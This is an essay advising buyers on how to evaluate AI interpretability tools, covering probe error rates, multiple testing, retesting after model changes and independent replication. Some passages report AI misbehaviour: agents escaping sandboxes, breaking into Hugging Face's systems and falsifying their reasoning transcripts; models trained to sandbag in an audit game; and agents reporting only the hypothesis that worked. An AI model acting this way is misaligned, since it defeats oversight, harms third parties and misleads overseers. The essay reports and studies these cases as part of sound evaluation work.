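The source of the cases matters as much as their number. At one fault per 1,000 conversations, pharmacists would have to read about 330,000 ordinary conversations to find 330 faulty answers, so the supplier can reasonably provoke faults instead. But the 5% then applies only to provoked faults, and customers may encounter subtler ones. The supplier should also give raw counts for each group, so the pharmacy can calculate the positive predictive value at its own base rate.

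Counting the discarded cases lowers the probe's catch rate from 95% (285 of the 300 faulty answers it scored) to 86% (285 of the 330 the supplier collected). The supplier should print both figures so that the pharmacy can decide whether long answers are common enough to matter, or whether a pharmacist should read all of them.

Trying 40 probes and keeping the best is normal practice, and it does no harm here because the supplier used March's answers to choose the probe and different answers to test it.

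### How many clean cases are enough

A supplier that finds no errors may be tempted to report an error rate of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a supplier tests n cases and finds no errors, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 cases without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. A bound of 0.1% requires 3,000 such cases. For a two-sided 95% interval, the upper end is about 3.7/n. Each error the supplier finds increases the number of cases needed to establish the same bound.

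| Errors found | 95% upper bound | Cases needed for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 |

Only cases where the error could have happened count towards n. If only three of 3,000 test answers are missing a warning, and the probe flags all three, its miss rate could still be as high as 63%. The cases also have to be independent. A supplier could reword 30 questions 100 times each and report 3,000 cases, but a probe that fails on one wording will probably fail on most of the others, so the test may provide little more evidence than 30 independent cases would.

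### Searching 10,000 features

The report must also say how many things the supplier tested before it found something. Suppose the supplier tests each of an SAE's 10,000 features for higher activity on answers with a missing warning, and counts any feature with p < 0.05 as a finding. As with the dead salmon, chance alone will produce about 500 findings. A sales document that showed only the best five would look convincing, and a reader who didn't know that 10,000 features had been tested could not tell that those five were noise.

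The problem remains even when some features are connected with the fault. If 100 are connected and the test detects 90 of them, the other 9,900 will produce about 495 false findings, so about 85% of the list will be wrong.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With 10,000 tests, each feature must reach p < 0.000005. This keeps the chance of any false finding to at most 5%, but many of the 100 real features will fail too. Holm's version compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10,000, the next with 0.05/9,999 and so on, stopping at the first failure. It gives the same guarantee and misses slightly fewer real features.

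An engineer looking for leads can usually tolerate some false ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

kth p-value ≤ (k / 10,000) × 0.10

It then keeps the first k features. Under fairly mild assumptions, on average no more than a tenth of the features on such lists will be false. If a list has 60 features, the engineer should expect up to about six of them to be false.

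Testing on new data is often a simpler protection. The supplier can search all 10,000 features on March's answers, pick the ten best and test only those on April's. It then has to correct for ten tests, so the threshold is 0.005.

When AI agents run the tests, it is easy to lose track of how many hypotheses were tried. An agent that tests 40 unrelated hypotheses at the 5% level has an 87% chance of at least one false finding, and its report may describe only the one that worked. Silico lets customers open the code behind a result, so a buyer could count the attempts, but the supplier should report the number.

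Alpman and Altun (2026) give a good example of how to report a search in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, which studies whether a probe trained on one language model works on another. They recorded their hypotheses and decision rules before running the experiments, used Holm's correction and reported the predictions that failed. For instance, they had expected one kind of probe to lose its advantage as the training data grew, but this didn't happen on any of their four tasks.

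### Templates that already exist

Medical researchers have standard checklists for similar reports. STARD 2015 has 30 items for studies of diagnostic accuracy, and TRIPOD+AI, from 2024, has 27 items for studies that develop or evaluate a prediction model. Lago and colleagues propose an explainability card with a quantitative half, covering their four criteria, and a descriptive half, covering the method, its context of use, its limitations and how the developer validated it.

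| Item in the error report | STARD 2015 | TRIPOD+AI | Explainability card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of cases | Yes | Yes | Partly, under validation |
| Threshold | Yes, and whether it was set in advance | Yes, and how it was chosen | No |
| Error rates with intervals | Yes | Yes | Scores for the four criteria; no rule on intervals |
| Discarded cases | Yes, in a flow diagram | Yes | No |
| Number of features searched | No | Partly, under choice of predictors | No |
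| Known failures | Under general limitations | Under general limitations | Yes, as specific conditions |
| Versions | Enough detail to repeat the test | Enough detail to use the model | Names the model and software |

STARD is the best starting point for a probe, because a probe is much like a diagnostic test. Its flow diagram follows every case from selection to result, so a supplier can't drop the 30 long answers without reporting it. TRIPOD+AI usefully adds performance in different groups of people and the results of any update to the model. The card is the only one of these templates designed for explanations, and it includes the conditions under which the method fails or misleads. Lago and colleagues also want it to list the method's assumptions, such as a stable underlying model. A supplier that listed that assumption would be acknowledging that its evidence no longer applies once the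 customer retrains the model.

None of them deals properly with searches through thousands of features, so a buyer has to add that line.

### What an accuracy claim can cost

Workado advertised more than 98% accuracy for its software, which classified text as human-written or AI-generated. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in April 2025 that the company lacked evidence for that figure. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), developers had trained or fine-tuned the underlying model to classify academic writing, but Workado's customers submitted marketing content. On non-academic AI-generated text, the model was right about 53% of the time. CyberScoop reported that Workado had taken the model from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A company that builds an interpretability product on someone else's SAE or language model likewise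 needs to run its own tests on its customers' material.

Taken literally, the published figure of 53% is the detector's sensitivity, the share of AI-generated text it caught. Without the share of human text it wrongly flagged, that figure doesn't quite support an FTC official's statement that the product "did no better than a coin toss". A detector that caught 53% of AI text and flagged 1% of human text would be much better than a coin toss, though far short of the advertised 98%. The regulator's summary would have been clearer with both error rates.

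The order bars Workado from advertising how well its detectors work without reliable evidence that is sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". Workado must keep that evidence, tell eligible customers about the settlement and send the FTC compliance reports. The proposed order also required it to post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim. The order imposes no fine, and most of it lasts 20 years.

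Pieces Technologies, whose software drafts clinical summaries for hospitals, settled with the Texas attorney general in 2024. Healthcare Dive reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. The two limits are equal. The attorney general called the figures likely inaccurate, but Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate. McDermott Will & Emery's *Texas AG's Landmark AI Settlement* notes that the settlement carried no financial penalty.

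The 3/n rule shows how much evidence such a claim needs. If the rate is per summary, someone would have to check 300,000 summaries against patients' records without finding a severe error. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, but checking 300,000 of them at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours. A supplier that advertises one error in 100,000 should be able to say who did the checking, or what faster method it used and how often that method misses errors. It also has to define "severe", because a narrow enough definition can make almost any error rate look small.

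Both cases ended in agreements, so no court decided how much evidence is enough. But they show that US authorities can act on AI accuracy claims without any law written for AI, and a supplier of interpretability tools makes the same kind of claim.

### Probes on a changed model

CyberScoop quotes the FTC settlement as requiring evidence when Workado first makes a claim and "each time such representation is made thereafter". By that standard, the pharmacy's supplier would need new evidence if the pharmacy fine-tuned its model in May, because the March report would describe a model that customers no longer used.

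Probes often survive a change to the model better than one might expect. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, which had no chat training. He then applied each probe unchanged to the developer's own chat version of the model and to a distilled version, fine-tuned on reasoning text that a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had helped produce. The training prompts put the same alarming words in safe and unsafe requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" On held-out prompts of this kind, the change in AUC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027.

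The threshold held up much worse. On a second set of prompts that sounded harmful but were benign, the probes flagged 29% to 42% on the base models, while the same probes at the same threshold flagged 38% to 68% on the distilled models. The AUC doesn't measure this change because it depends only on how the scores rank the prompts. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking stays the same but many more prompts cross the threshold. A supplier could therefore truthfully say that its probe "transfers" to the new model even if the pharmacists received twice as many false alarms.

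Alpman and Altun tried the harder task of transferring probes between models from different developers, whose activations have no dimensions in common. They ran 600 unlabelled sentences through both models, calculated the rotation that best lined up the two sets of activations and applied it to the probes. Probes that detected a property of the prompt, such as whether a request was unsafe, kept 94% to 99.5% of their advantage over chance.

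Probes carried over from one model to another did worse at predicting sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. The AUC of an ordinary probe fell from 0.82 to 0.62, and that of a simpler kind from 0.78 to 0.71. Part of the reason is that the models gave in to the user on different prompts, with agreement only modestly above chance (a kappa of 0.26), so no probe could have carried over perfectly. The test was small, with 32 claims and four models, but the explanation makes sense and probably applies more widely.

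The pharmacy's two probes therefore need different treatment when the model changes. The probe for dangerous combinations assesses the customer's question, so the pharmacists' verdicts stay correct whichever model answers. The probe for missing warnings assesses what the model does. A new version may give a warning that the old one left out, so pharmacists have to mark the new answers before anyone can calculate an error rate.

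Retraining a probe often takes less effort than determining whether the old one still works. On Alpman and Altun's four main tasks, a new probe trained on between four and 57 labelled examples did as well as the transferred one. They recommend retraining whenever the original labelled texts are available. The pharmacy has 1,000 labelled questions, so it has little reason to transfer the old combination probe.

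A change of customers can invalidate a threshold even if the model stays the same. Alpman and Altun set a threshold to give 5% false alarms on one kind of harmless prompt, then used it on another kind. The false alarm rate rose to 31% for the transferred probe and 27% for a probe trained directly on the model in use, so most of the increase came from the change of prompts rather than the transfer. Setting the threshold on the new kind of harmless prompt brought false alarms back to about 5%. The transferred probe then caught 81% of unsafe prompts, compared with 86% for the probe trained directly on the model.

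### SAEs on a changed model

The results for SAEs are less consistent. Tsatsos describes work by Kissane and colleagues, who used SAEs trained on base models to read the corresponding chat models. On Mistral-7B, replacing the real activations with the base SAE's reconstruction preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance, against 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat model. But on the first version of Gemma 2B, the base SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. Galichin and colleagues later found reconstructions 7% to 8% worse across three families of models. They also found that familiar features became active in different patterns. This is more worrying for a buyer, because a label written for the old model may be wrong for the new one.

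Companies also compress models to make them cheaper to run, for example by pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied official SAEs to pruned Gemma models. On Gemma 3 1B, the SAE normally leaves 1.1% of the variation in the activations unexplained. Removing half the weights with a method called Wanda raised that to 2.4%. Removing the smallest weights instead raised it to 7.7% and reduced the average number of active features from 11.4 to 4.5. A supplier that says its tool "works on pruned models" therefore has to specify the method and the amount of pruning.

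*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) reports more encouraging results. On a pruned Gemma-2-2B, the original SAE did about as well as one trained from scratch on the pruned model, with a modest loss in reconstruction. But part of that evidence comes from SCR and TPP, the two benchmark measures that Chanin's audit recommends dropping.

The only dependable check after a model changes is to run the tool on its actual job, because the obvious quicker checks of the model's internals have done badly. Tsatsos found that the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees in each successor model, but the size of the turn did not predict how well the probe worked. One reason is that a probe reads activations along a single direction, so movement at right angles to it leaves the score unchanged. Alpman and Altun found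 that more flexible ways of matching two models' activations fitted better but transferred probes less well. Reconstruction error can also be a poor guide. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs trained on fine-tuned models had much lower reconstruction error than SAEs trained on base models, yet the base-model SAEs were far better at detecting AI-generated text.

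### What to retest

Earlier evidence is a good reason to expect that a tool will still work after a small change, but the error rates were measured on the old version. How much testing the supplier must repeat depends on what changed.

| Change | What no longer holds | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or compression of the model | Thresholds, error rates, feature labels and circuit locations | The error report; paired questions for any SAE feature in use |
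| A different base model | All evidence about readings from the old model | Every test, starting with repeatability |
| New instructions to the model, such as "keep answers short" | Thresholds, because the instructions change the activations | False alarms on a few thousand sound answers, and misses on newly marked faulty ones |
| A retrained probe or SAE | Error rates and feature labels | The error report and the controls |
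| A new language model inside a diagnostic agent | The agent's record on false premises and planted faults | Those controls |
| New customers or a new language | Thresholds and error rates for that group | The error report on that group's questions |
| Training the model to lower a probe's score | All evidence for that probe | A different test that played no part in training |

The contract should require the supplier to name the language model its agent used for each report and to announce any change of model in advance. Silico's agents run on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the quality of a diagnosis could change without any update to Goodfire's own code.

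### A plan agreed in advance

Repeating every test after every small update would make the tool too expensive to use. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) addresses the same problem for makers of AI medical devices. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effect they could have. The FDA reviews this plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application for each one. Changes outside the plan still need a new application, as Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains. In slides on an earlier draft for all devices, the FDA asked manufacturers to define in advance what results would count as a pass. The IMDRF has since finalised principles for other regulators that want to adopt such plans,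 according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

The pharmacy and its supplier could write a similar plan for the missing-warning probe:

1. **Covered changes.** The pharmacy fine-tunes the same base model once a month on new customer questions. The supplier retrains the probe by the same method each time.
2. **Test.** Pharmacists mark the new version's answers until they have 300 with a missing warning and 3,000 without. The supplier sets the threshold on a separate batch.
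3. **Pass mark.** The probe misses no more than 22 of the 300 and raises no more than 45 false alarms in the 3,000.
4. **If it fails.** A pharmacist reads every answer to a question about two or more drugs until the supplier has fixed the probe.
5. **Outside the plan.** A new base model, a new language, or a decision to block flagged answers automatically instead of sending them to a pharmacist. Each of these needs a full evaluation.

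The pass mark allows for chance variation. A probe that still misses 5% of faults would miss 15 of the 300 on average, but more than 15 in over 40% of tests. With a limit of 22 misses, it passes about 97% of the time, while a probe that has got worse and now misses 10% passes only about 7% of the time. The pharmacy could lower that 7% by collecting more faulty answers. If the new version makes so few mistakes that pharmacists can't find 300, the pharmacy will have to accept a less certain result, though the probe will also have fewer mistakes to catch.

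Between updates, the pharmacy can track how often the probe flags an answer, which doesn't require anyone to mark answers. With the error rates in the supplier's report and one faulty answer in 1,000, the probe should flag about 1.1% of answers. If that rises to 3% in a month when nobody changed the model or the probe, customers are probably asking different questions or the model is making more mistakes, and a pharmacist should read a sample to find out which. Regulators are still working out what monitoring to require, and in August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how manufacturers should monitor generative AI devices after sale.

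A medical device's maker controls most changes to the device, but here the pharmacy can invalidate the evidence by fine-tuning the model, and the supplier can do so by changing the probe. Each has to tell the other before making such a change. The FDA also reviews a manufacturer's plan before approving the device, but nobody reviews the supplier's plan unless the pharmacy does or pays someone else to.

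## Having someone independent repeat the result

The supplier produced every figure in its error report, and it earns more if the tool looks good. Honest staff can still overlook a mistake, especially one that improves the results, because people seldom search hard for errors in an answer they hoped to get. The pharmacy therefore needs someone with no stake in the result to repeat the work.

### Three ways to repeat a result

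Researchers use "replication" for several different checks. Suppose the supplier reports that its probe misses 5% of the answers that lack a necessary warning.

| Check | What the outsider does | What agreement shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the code | Runs the supplier's program on the supplier's marked answers | The reported figures follow from the data and the program |
| Repeat the study with new data | Collects new answers from the same model and has other pharmacists mark them | The 5% was not peculiar to the supplier's cases |
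| Test the claim on a new model | Builds the same kind of probe for another developer's model | The method works beyond the model it was developed on |

The pharmacy uses one model, so it mostly needs the result repeated on new data. A supplier that advertises a method for models in general also needs tests on new models.

Rerunning the code is the easiest check, but it repeats any mistake in the program. If the program swaps the labels in one batch of answers, an outsider who reruns it will get the same swapped labels. Someone who writes a new program from the supplier's description is much more likely to notice the error.

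Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, had an AI agent run the code behind 30 pieces of interpretability research. More than 90% failed at least one check of reproducibility. This is less alarming given that AI agents had produced 20 of the 30, and that a piece passed a check only if it passed in all three of the agent's runs. Many faults were missing software packages or lists of the wrong length, which are often quick to fix. Others were more serious. In one, the repeat produced a circuit that overlapped with the original, but its quality score was 0.72 instead of 0.66 because the original calculation had covered only some of the examples.

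The three human reviewers, all co-authors of the paper, spent an average of 2.2 hours on each piece and found 87 problems. The agent found 67 of these and 51 that they had missed. Its judgements agreed with theirs more than 80% of the time, but only about 45% of the time when it could not run the code. A buyer who only reads a supplier's report is in much the same position as the agent without the ability to run code.

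*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* tests a claim on a new model. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, had found that some Claude models could sometimes notice when he inserted a concept into their activations. The paper lists three claims that would fit his data: large models in general gain this ability from post-training (the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant), only Anthropic's training produces it, or only the most advanced Claude models have it. The failure on Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, is evidence against the first claim but not the other two. Outsiders can't repeat the original experiment because they have no access to Claude's activations.

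### How often anyone has tried

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 interpretability claims with the evidence for them, and also looked for attempts to replicate the claims. They searched Google Scholar citations, posts on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), authors' retrospectives and GitHub issues, where programmers report problems with published code. If they found an attempt, they scored the claim as replicated, partly replicated or failed. They left the other claims unscored.

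Joshi and colleagues give no overall replication rate in their key findings, and their analysis program has the replication tables switched off. A buyer therefore can't learn from the study what share of interpretability findings hold up. They do give the status of a few papers. Several groups have independently replicated one paper on how a model carries out a mathematical task. Joshi and colleagues also count an evaluation of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as replicated because its result is consistent with other evaluations, which is a looser standard than repeating the evaluation itself.

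A published rate would still be hard to interpret, because an unscored claim may never have been tested, or someone may have tested it without success and not written it up. Much of the useful checking happens in comments and social media posts. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) cites a discussion of randomised SAEs in which researchers defended their claims and cleared up misunderstandings, and proposes storing such exchanges in a permanent repository. Until one exists, a buyer should ask the supplier to list every outside attempt to repeat its results that it knows of, including the failures.

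### The Duke genomic signatures

In 2006, Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University reported in *Nature Medicine* that they could predict which chemotherapy drugs would work on a tumour from patterns in the activity of its genes, which they called genomic signatures. Doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston were interested in using the method, and two statisticians there, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, tried to reproduce it.

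The published description was too vague to follow, so Baggerly and Coombes worked backwards from the raw data and the reported results. In some gene lists, every entry was off by one row and so named the wrong gene. Elsewhere, the Duke team had swapped the labels for cells that responded to a drug and cells that resisted it. A signature built on swapped labels could lead doctors to give patients the drug least likely to help them.

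Baggerly and Coombes published their first objections in November 2007. The Duke researchers replied that the method worked, and by 2008 the university had opened three clinical trials that used the signatures to choose patients' drugs. In *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines* (2009), the two statisticians set out five case studies and warned that simple errors might be putting patients at risk. Duke suspended the trials that autumn and asked outside experts to review the method. Baggerly sent the university details of further errors, but administrators did not pass them on to the reviewers. The reviewers supported the method, and Duke restarted the trials in early 2010.

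The trials stopped for good only after an unrelated discovery. In July 2010, *The Cancer Letter* reported that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes scholar. Duke suspended the trials again and ended them in November, four years after the original paper and after more than 100 patients had enrolled. *Nature Medicine* retracted the paper in January 2011, and in 2015 federal investigators found that Potti had included false data in his research.

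Baggerly and Coombes found the errors without new patients or a laboratory, though the work took them many months. They needed the raw data and had to rebuild the analysis themselves, since running Duke's program on Duke's files would probably have given the same result. The pharmacy should therefore insist on the individual scores and labels as well as the code, and finish the outside check before the release decision. It should also send the reviewers every objection it has received, because Duke used outside reviewers but controlled what they saw.

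### Sending samples with hidden answers

Outside organisations routinely check medical laboratories through proficiency testing. The US Code of Federal Regulations requires laboratories that perform more than the simplest tests to enrol with an approved organisation, such as the College of American Pathologists. For most tests, the organisation sends five samples three times a year without revealing the answers. Staff must handle the samples as they would a patient's, and may not send them to another laboratory or compare results with other laboratories before the deadline.

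The laboratory usually passes a round if at least four of its five answers are acceptable. A potassium result is acceptable if it is within 0.3 mmol/L of the target. A laboratory that fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, may have to stop offering the test. One round is a weak check, since a laboratory that gets only 80% of samples right would pass about 74% of the time. But a poor laboratory will find it hard to keep passing year after year.

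A university or testing body could make, say, 20 versions of an open-weight model, plant a fault in ten of them, and send all 20 to the supplier without revealing which ones are faulty. It would first publish a cryptographic hash of the answers, a short code that would expose any later change to them. The supplier would examine the models with the staff, software and time that an ordinary customer gets, and submit its verdicts before seeing the answers. A supplier that was only guessing would have about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right.

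A supplier could cheat in ways that a laboratory can't. It could subtract the public model's weights from those of a sealed model and examine only the differences. That would not help a customer whose model had the fault from the start. The testing body should therefore start from a private version of the model that it has trained on broad, harmless data. It should also give the ten clean models some narrow, harmless training, so that signs of fine-tuning don't reveal which models have the fault. Each round needs new models, because a supplier could keep the old ones and adjust its tool to them. For comparison, the testing body should also run a script that only chats with the models.

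The UK AI Security Institute ran a similar exercise in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones did. Methods that read the models' internals looked promising at first, but probes could misclassify models when the behaviour was new to the probes. Five models are too few to score a supplier, but a larger version would be a good basis for regular testing.

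### Goodfire inside OpenAI

Outsiders can repeat a study only if they have access to the model. Ai2, a US research institute, describes how Goodfire used Ai2's fully open post-training data and code to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test fixes. Anyone with enough computing power could check that work. To repeat a study on a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic, an outsider needs the developer's permission.

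An incident in July 2026 is a strong argument for deep access. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), they relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. It could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Henry found no mention of "interpretability" or "activation" in METR's 91-page report.

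Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught this incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. It has an interest in the answer because it does this kind of work. The argument is still convincing, since an evaluator can't examine a model that the developer no longer makes available.

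On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it was starting embedded assessments with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI, using Goodfire's own platform to monitor training runs, find faults and improve alignment. Their main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings as the work progresses.

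Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it won't independently show whether Goodfire's readings are correct. None of the four assessors is assigned to check Goodfire's tool.

Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI are closer to what replication requires. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose any refusal to confirm.

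Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviours such as deception, with results for both OpenAI and the public. This arrangement is useful, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

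The main argument for independence is financial. A supplier that depends on a developer for access or income may hesitate to publish a finding that would embarrass that developer. The Information reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while staff were trying to understand the summer's security breaches, and that OpenAI explored buying it for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz says Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it wasn't acquired. Goodfire also has backing from Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. It might therefore want to please OpenAI as a possible future buyer, while Anthropic, as an investor, might benefit from bad news about OpenAI. Neither relationship is evidence that Goodfire would distort a result, and turning down the money counts in its favour, but readers of its findings about OpenAI should know about both.

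OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which help with this problem, but dividing the work would help more. Goodfire could use its access to produce readings and write down what it predicts from them, and an assessor with no stake in the tool could then test those predictions on the same model.

### Are most neurons readable?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published an essay arguing that researchers can study a network's own neurons directly. The essay reports results for "neuron poles". A pole is one side of a neuron's output, either unusually high or unusually low. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

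If he is right, suppliers could do without SAEs, whose features depend on the random seed. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in this work during talks with Goodfire.

In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the way of counting have all changed since then, so it isn't clear how much of the rise each explains. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on how far one counts weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He regards such extensions as natural growth, citing a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself". That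 is plausible, but someone who already knows what a neuron responds to can usually think of a connection between the items.

The essay gives a good reason to want replication. In 2020, Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues published a circuit in which an image model's car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. The example helped persuade researchers that networks mix unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Cammarata now believes they misread it. He never saw another circuit like it and knows of no other published example.

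Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, is sceptical of this way of measuring progress. He published his argument ten months before the essay, so it is not a reply to these audits. As Joshi and colleagues summarise it, he argues that researchers should choose measurable tasks that would advance their ultimate goal and judge methods by results on those tasks. Henry quotes his team's view that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as those of agents that reason at length in complex environments. By this standard, even if the 90% figure were correct, Cammarata would also need to show that reading neurons helps people predict or fix what a model does.

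Anyone can download Qwen3-32B, so an outside group could check the 90% figure. It could draw 400 poles at random and, before looking at any of them, decide how to treat weak activations and what counts as "one job". One set of people would describe each pole from half of its texts. Others would use the description to predict when the neuron fires in the remaining texts, mixed with similar texts on which it doesn't fire. The group would repeat the test on a copy of the model with random weights. If the true share is 90%, the estimate from a sample of 400 would usually be within three percentage points.

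If the study confirmed the figure, the group could move on to a model from another developer. The group would still not know whether readable neurons together give a correct explanation of why a model leaves out a warning. To answer Nanda's objection, it would have to use the descriptions to find faults in sealed models and compare the results with those of someone who only chats with the models.

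### Who could do the checking

University groups are the obvious candidates to repeat results on open-weight models. They can publish what they find, but repeating someone else's work seldom helps an academic career. AI agents may reduce the labour involved. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a test in which three AI systems tried to reproduce 16 recent interpretability papers. Three human experts and two language models scored the attempts. The checking software also needs some scrutiny. Bai and colleagues built their agent partly on Scribe, a program from Goodfire, so anyone using it to check Goodfire's claims should confirm the main results another way.

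Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute would be well suited to run proficiency tests because they don't sell interpretability tools and can employ specialists and handle confidential models. But their access to closed models still depends largely on agreements with the developers.

Private auditors will soon have more of this work. Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. An Illinois law signed in July will require annual independent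 audits of large frontier developers from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

The reported terms of the accord and the Illinois law concern how developers manage risk. They neither require anyone to use an interpretability tool nor set an accuracy standard for one. An auditor would have a clear reason to test a tool only if a developer offered the tool's readings as evidence that a model was safe. The auditor could then ask for the error report and the results on sealed models, but would have to decide what counts as good enough.

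Neither set of rules covers a pharmacy chain or the company that sells it a probe, so the chain has to arrange its own check. It could pay a university group a fixed fee, whatever the result, to mark a new sample of answers and recalculate the error rates. The contract should give the group the code, the scores and the right to publish everything except customers' data and genuine trade secrets. Companies that use the same supplier could share the cost of rebuilding the analysis, but each would still need a test on its own model.

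## Matching the evidence to the decision

The right amount of evidence depends on how much harm a wrong reading could do and whether anyone would notice the mistake in time. Running every available test on a tool would take the pharmacy months, and many decisions don't require it. An engineer who wants an idea for the next experiment, for example, needs far less evidence than a company that has to explain a rejection to a job applicant.

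### Minimum evidence for four uses

The minimums in this table are a new proposal, not an existing standard. The numbers are judgements, and a buyer with more or less at stake should change them. The "script" is a program that sends the model hundreds of questions and summarises the answers.

| | Suggesting hypotheses | Changing training | Supporting a release | Filing an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
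| Analytical validity | At most 2 false findings on 10 false premises | All the negative controls for that kind of reading; same result with three seeds | 46 of 50 runs with defensible settings agree; no false findings on 20 negative controls; all 17 planted faults found at the weakest strength that would harm customers | As for a release, with agreement on the exact statement filed; an intervention behind every causal claim |
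| Predictive validity | None, because the engineer tests each lead | Error rates on new cases, marked by someone who did not supply the training labels | Error rates on a random sample of real cases, for each group of users | Changing a factor named in the explanation changes the decision as predicted in 95% of 300 new cases |
| Decision usefulness | Engineers find real faults at least as fast as with the script | The trained model beats one trained the cheapest other way on the same budget | Staff make fewer costly mistakes than with the script | People who read the explanation spot wrong decisions more often than people who don't |
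| Error reporting | Number of hypotheses tried | Both error rates, the number of signals tried and any loss of other abilities | The full error report, renewed after every change | The full error report and the share of runs that support the statement |
| Replication | None | The buyer repeats the result on its own data | An outsider repeats it on new data before the decision | An outsider chooses the settings and reaches the same statement |

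An engineer loses a day or two testing a bad hypothesis, and the failed experiment exposes the mistake. The supplier still has to report how many hypotheses its tool tried, so that the engineer knows how many failed experiments to expect.

Mistakes in training are harder to notice because they end up inside the model, but the company can measure the trained model before anyone uses it. Good evidence about the result can therefore make up for weak evidence about the mechanism. Goodfire's work on hallucinations comes close to meeting the requirements in this column. It falls short because Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final count, and nobody trained a comparison model with Gemini as the judge.

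In a release decision, the main danger is that the tool reports no fault and the team skips a test that would have found one, leaving customers to suffer the consequences. The supplier therefore has to show what its tool misses, by testing it on deliberately planted faults and checking ordinary answers that it did not flag.

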